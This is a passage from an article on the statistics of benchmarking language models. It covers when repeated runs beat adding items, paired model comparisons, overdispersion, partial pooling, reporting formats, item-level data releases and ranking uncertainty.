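| Split | 0.21 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Asking 2,000 different questions once each would give a standard error of 1.0 on all three. If new questions are freely available, adding them is at least as good as repeating runs for estimating the mean, and much better when the model's results are polarised.

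But someone has to write and check new items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, show that the most precise score for a fixed budget comes from

best *K* = √((*W* ÷ *B*) × (cost of an item ÷ cost of a run))

If an item costs as much as 100 runs, the best *K* is 10 on the Beta benchmark. On the split benchmark the formula gives zero, which in practice means one run.

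Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. With their typical *W* ÷ *B* of 0.28, five runs per problem are best if a problem costs as much as 88 runs. They calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs about 3.5 runs, but that allows fractions of a run. A whole second run is worthwhile only if a problem costs more than about seven runs.

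### Which questions the error bar covers

The formula gives the error in predicting accuracy on similar questions, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. NIST's other measure, benchmark accuracy, covers only the questions in the test. Its standard error excludes *B* and is √(*W* ÷ (*nK*)). After ten runs, this is 1.0 points on the uniform benchmark, 0.7 on the Beta benchmark and zero on the split one.

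A common mistake is to treat all 2,000 marks as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.0 on every benchmark. On the Beta and split benchmarks, that is too small for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' data, intervals calculated this way were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the existing ones. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

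An evaluator can get the standard error for generalized accuracy without estimating *B* and *W* by dividing the standard deviation of the item averages by √*n*. This assumes the items are independent. If several questions concern the same passage, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlated results within a group.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using the usual interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. In an extreme case, a model that gets all 20 items right has an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. The problem is smaller when the mean is further from 0% or 100%. Zhou and colleagues simulated 99-problem benchmarks with means between about 35% and 81%, and these intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the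 time.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, hard items lower both scores, so much of the between-item variance cancels in the difference:

(standard error of the difference)² = (variance of the difference in *p_i* + (*W* of model 1 + *W* of model 2) ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Suppose that two models each have accuracies that follow Beta(0.7, 0.3) on 200 items, with a correlation of 0.9 between their per-item accuracies. The standard errors of the difference, in percentage points, are:

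| Design | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Same items for both | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When two models answer the same items, ten runs reduce the smallest significant difference from 6.7 points to 2.8. Repeating runs helps much more here than when scoring one model, because run-to-run variation makes up most of the remaining error.

Wang found that noise from runs typically exceeded noise from items across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, when both models in a pair were tested on the same items. This was especially so at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from runs.

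For HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one run. Either pairing or averaging over runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

In another example, Wang compared, on 500 software repair tasks, two training methods that started from the same model. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

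Wang's result seems to conflict with the evidence that most of a polarised model's variance lies between items. But that variance includes difficulty that both models share, which cancels in a paired comparison. If two models have the same *B* and *W*, and their per-item accuracies have a correlation of *r*, the items contribute 2*B*(1 − *r*) and a single run of each contributes 2*W*. Runs therefore contribute more whenever

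*r* > 1 − *W* ÷ *B*

On the Beta benchmark, *W* equals *B*, so run noise dominates a comparison of two models if their correlation *r* is at all positive. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on Zhou's problems, about 80% of each model's variance lay between problems, but run noise would still dominate their comparison if *r* were above about 0.75.

The opposite happens when two polarised models fail different items. In Cacioli's comparison of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy shifted by 0.9 or more on at least 14% of the questions. These shifts imply that the difference in accuracy has a between-item variance of at least 0.11, while the two models' *W* values add up to about 0.04. The evaluator would need more questions to make that comparison much more precise, because more runs would do little.

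Averaging over many runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. With enough runs, a model with an accuracy of 0.61 on every item will reliably beat one with an accuracy of 0.60, but the evaluator still has to judge whether one percentage point matters.

### More variation than difficulty explains

Evaluators who test several systems often fit the Rasch model, which predicts success from a system's ability and a task's difficulty. In practice, the number of correct runs varies more than it would if each run were a coin toss with the predicted probability of success. Statisticians call this overdispersion.

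Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, tested a remedy on the competition problems of AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Their beta-binomial model draws a system's accuracy on each task from a Beta distribution centred on the Rasch prediction, with a single parameter *κ* that controls how closely accuracies cluster around their predictions. If *κ* is the sum *a* + *b* of the Beta parameters and *p* is the predicted accuracy, then

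variance of correct runs = *Kp*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*K* − 1) ÷ (*κ* + 1))

If the predicted accuracy is 0.5 and each of ten runs is an independent coin toss, the number of correct runs has a standard deviation of 1.6. With a *κ* of 1, the standard deviation is 3.7, and results of zero or ten become common.

The beta-binomial model fitted both benchmarks much better. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. An evaluator who used them could rank the systems correctly and still be far too confident about the size of the differences between them.

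*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find known software vulnerabilities, reports a similar improvement in fit over repeated passes. Neither result requires one run to influence the next. If a system has an accuracy of 0.9 on one task and 0.1 on another that is equally hard for most systems, its runs will look more alike than the Rasch model predicts.

### Borrowing strength from other items

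Five runs say little about a single item, but the results on all the other items show which accuracies are common. If a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* describes the whole benchmark, a better estimate for one item is

estimated *p_i* = (*a* + correct runs) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *K*)

After five correct runs out of five, this gives an estimated accuracy of 0.95 under Beta(0.7, 0.3) but only 0.80 under Beta(7, 3), where accuracies near 1 are rare. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the approach as partial pooling, a compromise between assuming all items are alike and estimating each one separately. It is particularly useful when some items have more runs than others.

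Pooling also helps predict all-*k* success when *k* is larger than the number of runs. The obvious method, which Li and colleagues used for their business tasks, is to raise each item's observed accuracy to the power *k*. Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, instead fitted a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to the counts from all items. They had 80 runs per item for 104 combinations of model and benchmark, so they could check predictions made from a few of them.

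With ten runs per item, the obvious method's estimates of all-60 success were off by an average of 12.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the fitted distribution. The obvious method needed roughly 30 runs per item to match the accuracy the fitted distribution reached with ten. The fit was best on a set of 3,600 science questions, partly because having so many items gives more information about the distribution's shape.

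Estimates from small benchmarks remain uncertain even after pooling. Tironi and colleagues' 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with five runs each.

Pooling has little advantage when *k* is no larger than *K*, and Tironi and colleagues recommend the direct estimate in that case. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this advice. They used half of their problems to predict the share of the other half that a model would pass in all five runs. A fitted Beta distribution was off by 7.9 points on average, while copying the share from the first half was off by 7.7.

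### How many runs to use

No single *K* suits every purpose:

| Aim | Runs per item |
|---|---|
| Estimate one model's mean | one, unless new items are expensive |
| Get a rough estimate of *B* and *W* | two or three |
| Draw a histogram of per-item accuracy | about ten |
| Compare two similar models | enough to make the run noise smaller than the item noise |
| Detect changes on individual items | about 50, as in Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT versions |
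| Estimate all-k success directly | at least *k* |

Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs, which is enough to show whether more runs are worth the money. However, their estimates of *W* ÷ *B* from such pilots had average errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, while the typical value was 0.34. For models that label data, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recommends at least five ratings per item to measure how strongly repeated ratings agree, and finds that ratings beyond ten add little.

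### A short reporting format

A developer can fit the main results into a small table. This example uses invented marks for 200 items with ten runs each:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 70.1% |
| Standard error for similar questions | 2.4 points |
| Standard error for these 200 questions | 0.7 points |
| Right in all ten runs | 76 items (38.0%) |
| Mixed | 111 items (55.5%) |
| Wrong in all ten runs | 13 items (6.5%) |
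| All-5 success | 46.5% |
| Items with 0, 1, 2 … 10 correct runs | 13, 10, 9, 9, 9, 10, 11, 13, 16, 24, 76 |

The last row gives the histogram as counts, with a large peak at ten and a small one at zero. A reader can calculate every other figure in the table from these counts. The developer should also state the model version, prompt, temperature and grading method, and should choose *k* for all-k success based on how often a user will repeat the task.

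If the table compares models, Miller recommends adding the difference in score for each pair of models, the standard error of that difference and the correlation between the two models' scores. A reader can't work these out from two separate histograms.

The developer should therefore also publish a file with one row for each run of each item. Stanford AIMS's *Large Language Monkeys* release, for example, includes the prompts, the model's solutions and a mark for every sample on 525 items.

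### Reporting results by subject

Subject scores show a different kind of unevenness. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single measure of it called HARMONY, which they calculated for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Their method first groups items for which a model predicts similar answers. Each group gets a weight

weight = (share of items) × exp(−((group accuracy − mean accuracy) ÷ *h*)²)

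where *h* sets how quickly the weight falls as a group's accuracy moves away from the mean. After rescaling the weights *q_j* of the *m* groups to add up to 1,

HARMONY = −(sum of *q_j* log *q_j*) ÷ log *m*

HARMONY is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when one group has nearly all the weight. It was low for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, because biology questions dominate the set. A model that is good at biology can therefore score well overall despite being weak in physics or geography.

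HARMONY can be hard to interpret because it combines the sizes of the groups with their accuracies. If one group has 90% of the items and another has 10%, HARMONY is only 0.47 even when the model is equally accurate on both. If two groups are the same size and the model scores 90% on one and 50% on the other, both are 20 points from the mean, so they get equal weights and HARMONY is 1, its maximum. A table of each subject's accuracy and number of items would avoid both problems. It should include standard errors, since a subject with 20 items and a mean of 0.7 has a standard error of about 10 points.

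HARMONY and subject tables don't show how results vary across repeated runs. If the failures on the split benchmark were spread evenly over subjects, every subject would have a mean accuracy of 0.7, just as on the uniform benchmark.

### Releasing item-level results

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers should publish the items, test conditions, model responses and marks alongside the total score. One of its examples is a basic deduction test in which the model must work out which animal a character fears. When the researchers grouped 1,000 items by which models got them right, the groups closely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name.

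Evaluation results are easier to combine when they share a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides one with fields for the settings, standard errors and confidence intervals, and an optional file for item-level results. Its repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The settings matter because they can change scores. In the paper's example, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one testing program and 48.8 with another.

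Publishing test items increases the risk of contamination. To limit this risk, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests keeping some items private, restricting access or publishing after a delay. Evaluators can also publish the marks under anonymous item numbers, without the questions. Readers could then check the error bars and count gains and losses between versions, but they couldn't look for faulty questions.

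An independent body can also run the tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see.

### Paying for repeated runs

Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, which is a serious objection when agents work for hours on each task. Much of that money would go to items whose results never change. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that stops testing an item once its results are consistent enough and uses the remaining runs on items with mixed results.

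The stopping rule must not end an item's runs too early. An item with an accuracy of 0.8 has a 51% chance of three correct runs in a row, so a rule that stopped after three correct runs would label many unreliable items as always right. The evaluator should also average within each item before averaging across items. Otherwise the mixed items, which get the most runs, would count too heavily in the mean.

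Publishing the results adds little expense because the model has already produced the answers, which only need to be converted, checked and uploaded.

### Ranking models with one number

A leaderboard can still sort by the mean if it also shows the mean's error. In comments on NIST's draft guidance, Princeton University researchers ask evaluators to treat reliability as a separate goal alongside accuracy. A leaderboard for agents that act without supervision could sort by all-k success instead of the mean. Doing so can change the order, as it did for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra on the simulated business tasks.

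Another option is an ability score from item response theory, which gives more weight to items that separate strong models from weak ones. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to calculate this score for thousands of models. An established program failed to produce an answer on four of the paper's six large benchmarks. Such programs can become unstable when nearly all models get an item right or nearly all get it wrong. An ability score is a single number, so it can't show whether a model's failures are consistent or random.

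Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that the order of models on MMLU also varied substantially between subjects. A leaderboard can show uncertainty about the order by giving each model a range of ranks. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the 95% range covered two to four places for every model but one.
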